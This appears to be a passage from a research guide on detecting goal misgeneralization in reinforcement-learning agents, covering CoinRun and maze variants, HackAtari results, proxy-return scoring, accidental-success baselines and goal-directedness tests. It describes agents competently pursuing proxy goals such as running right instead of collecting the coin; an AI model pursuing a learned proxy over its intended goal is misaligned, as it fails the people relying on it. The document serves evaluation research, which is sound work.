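Most of the candidate parameters come from published descriptions of CoinRun. In the 2018 version, according to Cobbe and colleagues, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 at random. The difficulty influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. These features vary in training, so they are weak candidates. The coin's position at the far right beside a wall and the agent's start at the far left are stronger candidates because they stay constant in training.

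The descriptions are less clear about the coin's appearance. Cobbe and colleagues (2020) write that every Procgen generator selects images and backgrounds, but they do not say whether the coin has more than one image. A tester would have to check this in the game's code. The table below assumes that the coin is always yellow.

These constants allow at least four proxies: move right, reach the end wall, reach whichever end of the level is farther from the start, and reach a yellow object. Each row of the table lists a change to one constant and what the tester learns if the agent reliably takes the coin.

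| Constant in training | Variant | Proxies refuted if the agent takes the coin | Proxies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Coin on a side platform in mid-level | Move right; reach the end wall; reach the far end | Reach a yellow object |
| Coin beside a tall wall | Coin at the right-hand end with no wall; a similar wall in mid-level, with platforms leading over it | Reach the wall | Move right; reach the far end; reach a yellow object |
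| Start on the left, coin to the right | Whole level mirrored | Move right | Reach the wall; reach the far end; reach a yellow object |
| Yellow coin | Blue coin in its usual place | Reach a yellow object (weak test) | Move right; reach the end wall; reach the far end |

Moving the coin to mid-level separates the intended goal from three of the four proxies, so it is the best variant to run first. Making the coin blue is the least useful change. An agent that always runs right would still collect the coin every time, passing the test even though it ignores coins. The variant is also a weak test of the yellow-object proxy, because an agent that seeks yellow objects would find none in the level and might run right anyway and collect the coin.

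The mirrored level shows why a tester should write out the predictions before changing anything. Moving only the agent's starting point a third of the way along the level would leave the coin to the agent's right, so all four proxies would still lead to it. Training kept the direction from the agent to the coin constant, and reversing that direction means moving both. Mirroring the level does this while keeping every distance the same, but it also requires the agent to run and jump to the left for long stretches, which it rarely had to do in training.

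If the agent runs past the coin in the middle of the level, that is evidence against both coin-seeking and yellow-seeking, but the agent may still be moving right, seeking the wall, or seeking the far end. The next variant should separate these three proxies. In a mirrored level, an agent that moves right would stay near its starting point, while one that seeks the wall or the far end would go left. The permeable wall that Langosco and colleagues used serves a similar purpose. Choosing each variant to separate the proxies that remain after the last one is a greedy strategy, and its guarantees depend on how many proxies the tester has listed.

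### When a variant is a fair test

A variant must leave the level solvable. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin only to places the agent could reach. In a maze, a shortest-path search can confirm that a route exists. In a platform game, whether a route exists depends on how far the agent can jump, so the tester may need a scripted player or an agent trained on the variant to check.

Ordinary levels can be unsolvable too. The Procgen designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game can be solved, but *Procgen Benchmark* reports a bug in Jumper, where a rabbit looks for a carrot. In about 7% of levels, the rabbit starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot, and the episode ends after one action, nearly always without reward. The maintainers left the bug in so that published results would stay reproducible. A tester should therefore measure the share of impossible levels in both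 the training distribution and the variant.

After the change, it must also still be clear what the intended goal requires. The yellow gem and the red line met this condition only if the designer had already decided that shape defined the goal. A blue coin is a milder case of the same problem, since most people would still call it a coin. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the reward differs between levels, the agent often needs some indication of the current goal so that one policy can solve them all. Changing only the size of the reward, or which object gives it, tests nothing if the picture stays the same, because an agent that has stopped learning never sees the reward and will behave exactly as before.

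Nothing else should change with the parameter, which is easy to get wrong in code. A seeded generator uses a sequence of random numbers in order. If the new rule for placing the coin takes one extra number before the generator lays out the platforms, every later choice uses a different number, and the same seed produces a different level. Drawing the coin's position last, or from a separate random sequence, avoids this.

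Testing an agent on a different version of a game can also change more than the intended parameter. The original CoinRun painted two small squares in the corner of the picture to show the agent's velocity, but the Procgen version does not by default. An agent trained on the original and tested on a Procgen level with a moved coin would therefore face two changes, the coin's new position and the missing velocity squares.

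*AutoEnv* (2025) contains an example of an unintended difference. The project used language models to generate game-like environments, some of which reversed the usual meanings of things in the game. Seven language models scored higher on the reversed environments than on the ordinary ones. The researchers then took ordinary environments and reversed only the apparent meanings, keeping the rules the same. Scores fell, so they concluded that the original reversed environments had probably come out simpler in other ways.

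*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) offers a useful rule, which is to choose changes that simplify the task. Its researchers built HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games that are mostly simpler than the originals, so people should do at least as well on them. If an agent does worse on a simplified game, extra difficulty is a less likely explanation, although a game that is easier for people may still be harder for a network.

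Finally, the change should not introduce a new cue that could itself attract or repel the agent. Putting the coin on a side platform is risky if training levels had no side platforms. To check for this, the tester can build the same levels without the coin and compare how often the agent visits the platform. The wall variant in the table has a similar problem. The agent could not get past the wall in training, so the variant needs extra platforms to be solvable, but those platforms are also new. Two of the conditions therefore conflict. The tester can measure how much the platforms matter with a control level that includes them but keeps the wall at the end.

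### Exposing the hidden parameters

Many of these checks require more control than Procgen provides. In Leaper, a game about crossing roads and a river, the user cannot choose the number of lanes. Switching the difficulty mode changes several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of lane count. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode levels.

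They rewrote the source code of all 16 games to expose more than 200 parameters by name. These cover game mechanics such as maximum episode length, reward size, the agent's speed and jumping ability, map size, and features specific to one game. In their example code, one copy of Ninja has two to six sections per level, and a later setting fixes the number at one. The user can give each parallel copy of a game different settings and change them between episodes. The extra control makes each step of the game about 10% slower.

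C-Procgen can also report the parameter values used to generate each episode. A tester can use these records to confirm that the training levels and the variant differ only in the intended parameter. The tester can also sort an agent's existing results by, for example, the number of sections to see where it does badly.

C-Procgen does not cover everything on the tester's list, though. None of Tan and colleagues' example parameters controls where the goal object appears. A rule such as "put the coin at the end" is not a number that a programmer can simply expose as a setting, and Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to change it. Reward parameters don't help, for the reason given above, and parameters such as jumping ability mostly test skill.

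Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that so many parameters are hard to manage and that they provide no standard way of evaluating agents. Two hundred parameters across 16 games average about 13 per game. With just two values each, 13 parameters allow 8,192 combinations but only 13 single-parameter changes. This is a practical reason to start with one-factor variants and to choose them by which proxies they separate.

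### New values and new combinations

Kirk and colleagues classify tests by how the new parameter values relate to those used in training. In interpolation, every value lies within its training range. In extrapolation along one factor, a single parameter takes a value outside its training range. In combinatorial interpolation, each value is familiar but the combination is new.

Their example uses friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others, gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. Setting both to 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values. Setting friction to 0.2 takes it outside its training range.

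New combinations are especially useful for testing goals because the agent has met every ingredient before, so a failure is less likely to come from the strangeness of the level. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses this kind of test for simulated robots that follow written commands. In training, the camera views for one group of tasks came from one side, and those for another group came from the other side. The test swapped the views and measured how often a robot ignored its command and carried out the tasks that had gone with that view in training.

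Such a test is possible only if the generator varied both factors in training. Leaper's generator, for example, varies the numbers of road lanes and river lanes, but tends to make both large or both small, according to the 2020 paper by Cobbe and colleagues. A level with many road lanes and few river lanes would combine familiar values in an unusual way, but it would probably reveal little about goals, since the finish line is on the far side in either case.

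In CoinRun, the coin was always at the same horizontal position relative to the level during training, so moving it requires the agent to extrapolate. Kirk and colleagues warn that standard reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect correct behavior at values never seen in training. They rank extrapolation as harder than handling new combinations of familiar values, and hardest for unordered features such as color schemes, which have no trend to continue. On this view, it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to pass the moved-coin test.

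But the classification depends on how the tester describes the level. The agent's view moves with it through the level, so it has seen the coin at various distances, and it has seen many mid-level platforms. It has never seen the coin on such a platform with no end wall nearby. In terms of what the agent sees, a moved coin is much closer to a new combination of familiar parts than to a new value. It is a fairer test than, say, a coin in a color that never appeared in training.

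### Which suspects to test first

There can easily be more possible proxies than there is time to test. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that correlate with the intended goal in training and are easier to learn than the goal itself. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features, because it uses features that the network's design favors, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. In CoinRun, moving right correlates perfectly with reaching the coin during training and involves mostly one action. Collecting keys is a denser goal than opening chests.

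If a feature correlated perfectly with the intended goal in training, that is a good reason to test it early, but a feature can't be ruled out just because the correlation was imperfect. Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top right. The corner then only roughly indicated where the cheese was, yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

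Simplicity is harder to use, because a feature that is simple to describe may not be simple for a network to learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments disagreed with Brown and Young's about whether agents mostly follow color or shape, so a tester who used either result to rank candidate features in the other game would have put the wrong one first. Ranking candidates by correlation and density is safer, as is testing both color and shape whenever an object's appearance stayed constant during training.

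### Generating and choosing tests automatically

The five steps test only the regularities that someone has noticed. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the preference for a green line over a yellow gem because they tried a second line color. In 2025, *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* described methods for automatically detecting and correcting such correlations as underexplored. Later work automates parts of the process.

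The marking step is the easiest to automate. A program can generate thousands of levels, record each object's position and color and the number of objects of each type, and list every quantity that never changes or always changes with another. For CoinRun, it would flag the coin's position as a fraction of the level's width, but only if someone had chosen to record that fraction.

Another approach is to search for levels on which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of search to choose training levels, and it could also select tests. Regret is a better score than low return, because low return would favor levels where the cheese is walled off. However, high regret can come from either a wrong goal or a lack of skill, and the search cannot find levels outside the generator's range.

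A tester can have a language model write new environments instead of searching through existing ones. *AutoEnv* produced environments for an average of about $4.12 each from 100 themes, 25 of which people reviewed and modified. At that price, a tester could afford hundreds of variants. But its reversed environments were unintentionally simple, which shows that a generated variant can violate the one-change condition by accident. Having a language model edit one rule in an existing generator is probably safer than having it write a new environment.

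Brown and Young avoided choosing a parameter by testing every pair from a set of 24 objects. The objects varied only in color and shape, though, so these tests could not have revealed an agent that was following position. Brown and Young treat the problem as predicting what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment from how it was trained. Reliable predictions would let a tester start with the variants where failure is most likely.

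Reading the policy directly may reveal a proxy that nobody listed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, which trains policies as decision trees that people can read as if-then rules. One case study used a small grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could detect the misgeneralization from the tree, without first designing test cases. They then confirmed it on levels that changed two factors at once, with the goal placed at random and the lava in varying places.

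Most agents are neural networks, which are much harder to read. HackAtari argues that altering the environment is the only explicit way to expose a network's shortcuts. Maps of the pixels that influence a Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles but don't show what the agent uses each object for, so a viewer could easily assume that it uses all three as a person would.

None of these methods takes a generator's code and returns variants that separate the intended goal from its likely proxies. Anyone building such a method would need to test it on cases with a known answer, which researchers can create deliberately. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 questions that typically call for web search and 500 that typically call for a Python interpreter. The researchers inserted one cue per training run into all the questions of one type, so that they could attribute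 any change in tool choice to that cue. An automatic method that failed to find a planted cue would be unlikely to find an accidental one.

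## Telling a wrong goal from a harder task

When an agent's score falls on a well-chosen variant, the tester still has to work out why. Suppose two CoinRun agents each collect the moved coin in 50 of 100 levels. The first always runs to the right end, and in half the levels happens to touch the coin on the way. The second heads for the coin every time, but dies in half the levels because the coin now sits among obstacles. Both average 5 points out of 10, although only the first has learned the wrong goal. A score can also fall because the variant offers fewer points, for example when walls seal off the cheese in a maze.

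A tester can reduce this ambiguity by choosing changes that do not make the task harder and by recording the agent's behavior as well as its score.

### Procgen's difficulty modes

Procgen's difficulty setting is a poor source of variants for testing goals. Easy and hard mode are two level distributions for the same game, and each contains both simple and difficult levels. Depending on the game, hard mode can have a larger world, more objects or a more demanding layout.

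The modes also differ in how many points are available. In Miner, where the agent digs for diamonds, Cobbe and colleagues give a maximum score of 13 in easy mode and 20 in hard mode, which suggests that hard levels contain more diamonds. In the shooting game StarPilot, near-optimal play earns about 64 points in easy mode but only 35 in hard mode. A StarPilot agent that played almost perfectly in both modes would therefore score about 45% lower in hard mode.

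Some games also have a memory mode, which enlarges the world. In Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist, the mode limits the agent's view to a small patch around it. In CaveFlyer and Jumper, it stops the generator from removing paths that do not lead to the goal. Cobbe and colleagues say that six games support this mode, but they list seven, including CoinRun. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2022), which used the mode, lists six and leaves out CoinRun.

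A difficulty mode is a held-out variant only if the agent trained in a different mode, and researchers normally train and test in the same one. Cobbe and colleagues use hard mode for both by default. They offer easy mode to researchers with less computing power, because training in it takes about an eighth of the computation. Langosco and colleagues also trained their agents in hard mode, so unmodified hard levels would have been an ordinary test for those agents. Paischer and colleagues trained and evaluated their agents in memory mode.

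Even when the modes differ, switching between them changes several things at once and may leave the suspected correlation intact. A hard CoinRun level still ends with a coin at the far right. If an agent trained in easy mode scores lower on hard levels, the jumps may be too difficult for it. If it scores just as well, it may still be running right and ignoring coins.

Memory mode has a different problem in Maze. The agent sees only a small patch of the maze, usually without the cheese in it, so it has to search and remember where it has been. Langosco and colleagues trained agents without memory, which would probably have done badly in this mode whichever goal they had learned.

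Switching modes can still be a useful control because it leaves the correlation intact. If an agent trained in easy mode also does well on ordinary hard levels but misses the coin when it is moved, a general inability to handle harder levels is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Making the game easier

HackAtari, the set of mostly simplified Atari games described earlier, takes the opposite approach from a harder mode.

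The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) change a game while it runs by overwriting values in its memory. *HackAtari*, their paper, describes how they found the right values. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step, so they had to overwrite the other.

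Their LazyEnemy variant targets the shortcut in which Pong agents infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. While the ball is traveling toward the agent, the modified game holds the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting it to its previous height. The paddle moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball. It therefore stops indicating the ball's height just when the agent has to decide where to go. The change should also make the game easier, because the opponent has less time to get into position.

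StoppedCars is a variant of Freeway, a game in which a chicken scores by crossing a busy road. In the original, a car that hits the chicken knocks it back and immobilizes it for a few seconds. In StoppedCars, the cars are visible but do not move, which should make crossing trivial.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports how six types of agent did on these variants after training only on the original games. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm behind most of the CoinRun and maze agents described so far, scored 18 on the original game and −15 on LazyEnemy. Four other types also went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA, an agent designed for training on many machines, dropped only from 9 to 6.

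On StoppedCars, four of the six agent types made almost no crossings, although each had averaged between 27 and 34 in the original game. The PPO agent's crossings fell from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agent's rose slightly, from 33 to 35.

### How people did on the same changes

To test whether the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variant of each. Each person practiced a single original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played its variant for 15 minutes. The participants were 18 to 73 years old, with an average age of 33. The researchers avoided professional players because their general skill at video games might have hidden any difficulty in adapting.

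The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight people per game. It also gives two figures, 30 and 32, for the number of variants in the agents' wider test on 17 games. Its full list contains 32.

To compare people with agents, the researchers calculated a performance change for each game:

change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] / |original score − random score on original|

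The random score is what an agent gets by pressing buttons at random. Subtracting it matters because random play can earn more points on a variant than on the original game. Suppose an agent scores 30 on the original game and 12 on the variant, while random play scores 0 and 10. The agent's raw score has fallen by 60%, but its advantage over random play has fallen by 93%, from 30 points to 2.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, 11 of them by a large amount. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for each robbery. They fell more on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changes the maze. The researchers suggest that these players may have been tired, since most had already begun to do slightly worse on the original maze, or may have learned routes that did not work in the new one.

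IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from images, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost even more.

However, the comparison favors people because the agents could not learn during the test, whereas people had 15 minutes to notice what had changed and adjust. People also played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The study shows that people can quickly learn to do well on most of the variants. This is good evidence that the variants are easier for people, but weaker evidence that a player with the right goal would do well from the first attempt.

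The size of the agents' losses is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, HackAtari has no standard scale of difficulty. A 50% loss on one variant may not mean the same as a 50% loss on another.

### Easy for people, unfamiliar to a network

A more serious objection is that a change can make a game easier for people but produce images unlike any in the agent's training. The agent's score may then fall because its policy is brittle (small changes to the picture disrupt its choice of actions), even if it has not learned a different goal.

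Several HackAtari results support this objection. In Space Invaders, one variant moves the player's shields three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice. The score of an agent trained with DQN, an older algorithm, fell from 4,173 to 475. It is hard to think of a wrong goal that a three-pixel shift would reveal. In River Raid, changing the colors cut the PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, and in Boxing, coloring the player red cut its score from 99 to −1. The agent may have relied on color to locate important objects, but losing nearly all of its score looks more like a capability failure than competently pursuing another goal.

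In Freeway, too, scores seem to depend on exactly what is on the screen. Like StoppedCars, a second variant removes the danger of moving traffic, apparently by parking the cars at the edge of the screen. The PPO agent made 39 crossings on this variant and about 8 on StoppedCars, while the IMPALA agent made 11 and 35. If an agent's score depends this much on where the stationary cars are, results on StoppedCars alone are weak evidence about its goal. An agent that failed may have learned to wait for a gap in the traffic, in which case it would wait forever for a stationary car to pass.

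One way to separate the two explanations is to test agents that do not learn from raw images. The researchers did this with object-centric agents, which receive information about the game's objects, such as their positions, instead of the full picture. Color changes had little effect on them. Several scored over 90 in Boxing with the red player, where the image-based PPO agent scored −1. Most gameplay changes still caused them large losses. Unfamiliar colors cannot explain those losses, but unfamiliar arrangements of objects could, so the losses do not prove that the agents learned a wrong goal. The best object-centric agents, which use decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

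Another useful control is to train a new agent on the variant and see how well the same kind of network performs. Delfosse and colleagues did this in their earlier study, which used shorter training and much smaller groups of human players, some as small as three.

| Game and change | PPO on original | Same agent on variant | PPO trained on variant | People, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
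| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, the newly trained agents did about as well as agents normally do on the original game. This kind of network can therefore learn to play the variants well, so the original agents' scores must have fallen because of what they had learned. The Pong row also shows that a large fall in score does not necessarily mean low skill. After its score fell by nearly 29 points, the PPO agent was still about as good as the human players, who lost heavily at both versions.

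The changes in the Kangaroo and Donkey Kong rows remove the dangers, so people can walk to the end of the level, but agents trained on these variants also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents never learned to reach the end because they were never rewarded for it in training. The agents trained on the variants probably had the same difficulty finding any reward. A score of zero in these games therefore does not show that an agent can reach the end but does something else instead.

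HackAtari is good at exposing brittleness and shortcuts, both of which are worth finding. But to conclude that an agent has the wrong goal, a tester also needs evidence that the agent is still competently pursuing some goal.

### Measuring return under the proxy goal

The most direct evidence of this kind is how well the agent does at the suspected proxy. A tester can write the proxy as a second reward function and use it to score the agent's behavior on the variant, but not to train the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this to check whether low scores in their mazes came from goal misgeneralization.

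They first confirmed that their agents were competent on ordinary levels, where the cheese is in the corner. In both cheese games, every training method produced a high return on 256 such levels. In the keys-and-chests game, every agent did well on ordinary levels except one, which had trained entirely on levels with many keys and few chests and so was unfamiliar with the ordinary ones.

They then scored the same agents under the proxy goal on levels where the two goals differ. In the corner maze, the proxy reward was 1 point the first time the mouse reached the corner. As the return from cheese fell across training conditions, the return from the corner rose. The mice could still navigate the maze well, because they were reaching the corner.

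In another of their games, Cheese on a Dish, the cheese always or nearly always sits on a dish during training, and the test places the two separately. Touching either one ends the episode, so every episode counts toward the cheese, the dish or neither. This makes the measurement cleaner than in the corner maze, where a mouse could visit the corner and then go on to the cheese, earning both rewards.

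Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish easy to notice. The agent receives each level as a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of thing is, and they included six identical grids for the dish but only one for the cheese. This makes the game useful for checking whether a scoring method can detect a wrong goal, but less useful for estimating how often agents learn one by themselves.

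The combination of scores is much more informative than any one of them:

| Return on ordinary levels | Intended return on variant | Proxy return on variant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal on this variant |
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy goal |
| High | Low | Low | The agent has lost its skill on this variant, or pursues a proxy that the tester has not listed |
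| High | High | High | The variant does not separate the goals, or the agent pursues both |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned to play well |

"High" and "low" returns need reference points. Some of these mazes are impossible to solve, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the return of agents trained entirely on levels with relocated cheese as the highest they could expect. For proxy return, a reasonable low baseline is what a cheese-seeking agent earns under the proxy goal, because a mouse that wanders or searches for cheese will sometimes pass through the corner.

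An agent that succeeds on ordinary levels may still lack the skill to succeed on the variant. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training distribution, counting cases where the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin, counting cases where the agent missed the coin and reached the end. A tester can learn more by counting how often, on the variant, the agent takes the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither. If it does neither on a large share of levels, that would suggest that moving the coin made the game harder for the agent.

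### Accidental success

A tester also has to subtract the successes an agent would have had without pursuing the goal. In the *CoinRun* comparison described earlier, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The baseline ignored the picture and chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right.

With this many levels, the remaining difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the trained agent was attracted to coins. That agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so it probably got further through each level and passed more coins. The researchers also offer this explanation.

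The baseline should therefore be an agent that ignores the coin but is as skilled as the agent being tested. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by using an agent that could not see the coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it and ran to the end somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may have responded to the coin a little, although they generally ran past it. The scores in the two studies are not directly comparable because the researchers built their baselines differently.

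The simplest way to match skill is to compare the agent with itself. The tester runs it on the variant with the coin erased and counts how often it passes through the place where the coin would have been. If it reaches that place as often as when the coin is visible, the coin has no detectable influence on where it goes. Erasing the coin makes the picture slightly unfamiliar, but the coin is out of view for most of a CoinRun level.

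Once there is a baseline, the tester can rescale the score so that accidental success counts as 0 and perfect success counts as 1:

adjusted score = (agent's score − baseline score) / (maximum score − baseline score)

On this scale, the CoinRun agent's 59.13% becomes 0.08. The agent that had continued to learn on moved-coin levels collected the coin in 71.70% of them, which becomes 0.36. The second agent's raw score is only about a fifth higher than the first's, but it beat the baseline by more than four times as much. Its adjusted score is still far from perfect, so even an agent that turns back for coins can miss many of them.

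Procgen uses this formula to average scores across games, and takes the baseline from an agent trained with its view blanked out. Cobbe and colleagues put such an agent's score at 5 out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun levels, so it finishes about half of them without seeing anything. In Maze, it scores 4 in hard mode and 5 in easy mode. These figures apply only to the standard generator. Moving the coin or the cheese changes how often an agent would find it by accident, so the tester has to measure the baseline again on the variant.

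### Testing whether behavior is goal-directed

Proxy return can detect only the proxies a tester has thought of. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test, outlined earlier, of whether any goal explains the behavior better than a fixed set of reactions does. They took the method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, who call the goal-seekers "agents" and the sets of reactions "devices".

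The test starts from a recorded path τ, which lists where the policy went and what it did. It then calculates two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

In the first line, R is a possible goal, p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing that goal would take the path τ, and η(R) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The sum runs over all the goals under consideration. The second line does the same for devices, where each d is one set of reactions. A policy counts as goal-directed if its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second.

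Direct paths are evidence of a goal because a mouse seeking that goal is far more likely to take them than a mouse moving at random. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and takes ten steps, each of which is the only best move toward a particular corner. Langosco and colleagues assume that a goal-seeker makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the best one, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A mouse heading for the corner would then take this exact path with a probability of about 0.12, compared with about 0.000001 for a mouse moving completely at random. Even if the corner is only one of 400 equally likely goals, it adds 0.12/400, or 0.0003, to the total probability that a goal-seeking mouse takes this path, which is still about 300 times the random figure.

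Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were reaching each accessible cell, plus reaching the intended goal, which could move from one path to the next. The devices could detect only the kind of cell directly in front of them: empty, wall, start or goal. Each device had a fixed response to each kind, apart from occasional random moves.

The researchers constructed the paths, rather than taking them from trained networks, to imitate ordinary success in training and the three outcomes in the small maze described earlier. For the capability failure, the path starts in an unfamiliar cell and moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorized route, it follows that route to the goal. The other three paths each take the shortest route, to the goal in its usual cell for ordinary success, to the goal's old cell for goal misgeneralization, and to its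 new cell for robust success.

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means the explanation fits the path better. The last column gives the resulting probability that the path came from an agent.

| Behavior | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
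| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separated the capability failure from the other three cases. It cannot tell goal misgeneralization from robust success by itself, because the agent is goal-directed in both, so the tester also needs to know whether the agent earned the intended reward. The same calculation can then suggest which goal the agent was pursuing. The tester multiplies p(τ | R) by η(R) for each possible goal, and the goals with the highest products best explain the path. In the misgeneralization case, the old cell should have the highest product.

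These results show that the definition gives sensible answers in a case where the researchers already knew the answers. Applying it to CoinRun would be much harder. The tester would need a list of possible goals and a reasonable estimate of how likely each one was, and would then have to calculate how an agent with each goal would behave. Langosco and colleagues suggest training a separate agent for every goal and recording its paths, but acknowledge that this would take far too much computation. They add that systems of several interacting agents do not fit naturally into the framework.

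The answer also depends on which devices the tester includes. The devices in the grid were very simple, so they could rarely produce a long, direct path around walls. A more capable device, such as one that runs right and jumps whenever it sees an obstacle, could explain much of what the CoinRun agent did. The tester might then classify that agent, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, as a device with no goal. The maze agents would be harder to explain this way because they had to respond to the layout of the walls.

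A tester can apply the same reasoning to a short list of goals and look only at the moments when they require different actions, such as the junction where the routes to the cheese and to the old corner separate. An agent that turns toward the corner there in maze after maze, and then reaches it without getting lost, is still competent. If it stops or wanders at the junction instead, it may just be unable to cope with the change.

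## How many variants, levels and training runs are needed

To test an agent's goal, the tester must choose how many variants to build, how many levels of each variant the agent plays, and how many independently trained agents to test. More variants can rule out more proxies, more levels give a more precise success rate for one agent on one variant, and more agents show how consistently a training method produces the same goal. A large number of one cannot make up for a small number of another. Brown and Young, for example, ran nearly three million test episodes but used only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results cannot show how much a second agent with the same training would differ.

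### Refuting proxies and identifying the learned one

One variant can rule out several proxies at once. The table shows what an agent with each goal would do on the four CoinRun variants described earlier, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and never touches a coin by accident. The table also treats the blue coin as a reliable test for yellow-seeking, though it may not be.

| Goal | Coin in mid-level | No wall at the end | Mirrored level | Blue coin |
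|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Move right | Misses it | Takes it | Misses it | Takes it |
| Reach the end wall | Misses it | Misses it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Reach the far end | Misses it | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Reach a yellow object | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Misses it |

An agent that takes both the mid-level coin and the blue coin has none of the four proxy goals, so two variants are enough to refute all four. Finding the smallest such group of variants is a set-cover problem. Each variant corresponds to the set of proxies it would refute, and the task is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every proxy.

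A greedy tester picks the variant that refutes the most remaining proxies at each step. If the smallest group that refutes all N proxies has M variants, this method picks at most M(ln N − ln M + 1) variants, according to *A Tighter Analysis of Setcover Greedy Algorithm for Test Set* (2007). With 20 proxies and a smallest group of three, that is at most eight variants. For short lists, a computer can try every combination.

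Identifying which goal the agent learned usually takes more variants, because each candidate goal has to produce a different pattern of results. Agents that move right, seek the wall or seek the far end all miss the mid-level coin, so that result does not tell them apart. All four variants in the table are needed to distinguish the candidates. For instance, only the mirrored level separates moving right from seeking the far end, and only the blue coin separates seeking coins from seeking yellow objects.

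Computer scientists call this the test-cover problem. *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem* (2012) defines a version in which the chosen tests must separate every pair of candidates. Separating n candidates takes at least log₂ n pass/fail tests, rounded up, because k tests have only 2ᵏ possible patterns of results. *Parameterizations of Test Cover with Bounded Test Sizes* (2012) gives this limit. Five candidates therefore need at least three tests, and with these variants they need four.

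A tester who starts with the mid-level coin and chooses each later variant after seeing the previous result would need at most three variants to identify any goal in the table. It helps to record where the agent goes as well as whether it takes the coin. A single level with the coin, another yellow object, a tall wall and the far end in different places could distinguish most of the goals, but it would be much less like the training levels.

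### Inferring a reward from chosen environments

These methods need a list of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works backward from an agent's behavior to the rewards that would explain it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments it acts in. Their model has d states, such as the cells of a grid, and the reward assigns a number to each one. An environment determines how actions move the agent between states, so a maze with different walls is a new environment. The observer sees what the agent would do in every state and assumes the agent acts optimally.

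Each observed choice rules out the rewards under which another action would have been better. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy π, and P_a the corresponding matrix for action a. With I as the identity matrix and γ as the discount factor, a reward R explains the policy exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. After several environments, the remaining candidates are the rewards that satisfy every environment's inequalities.

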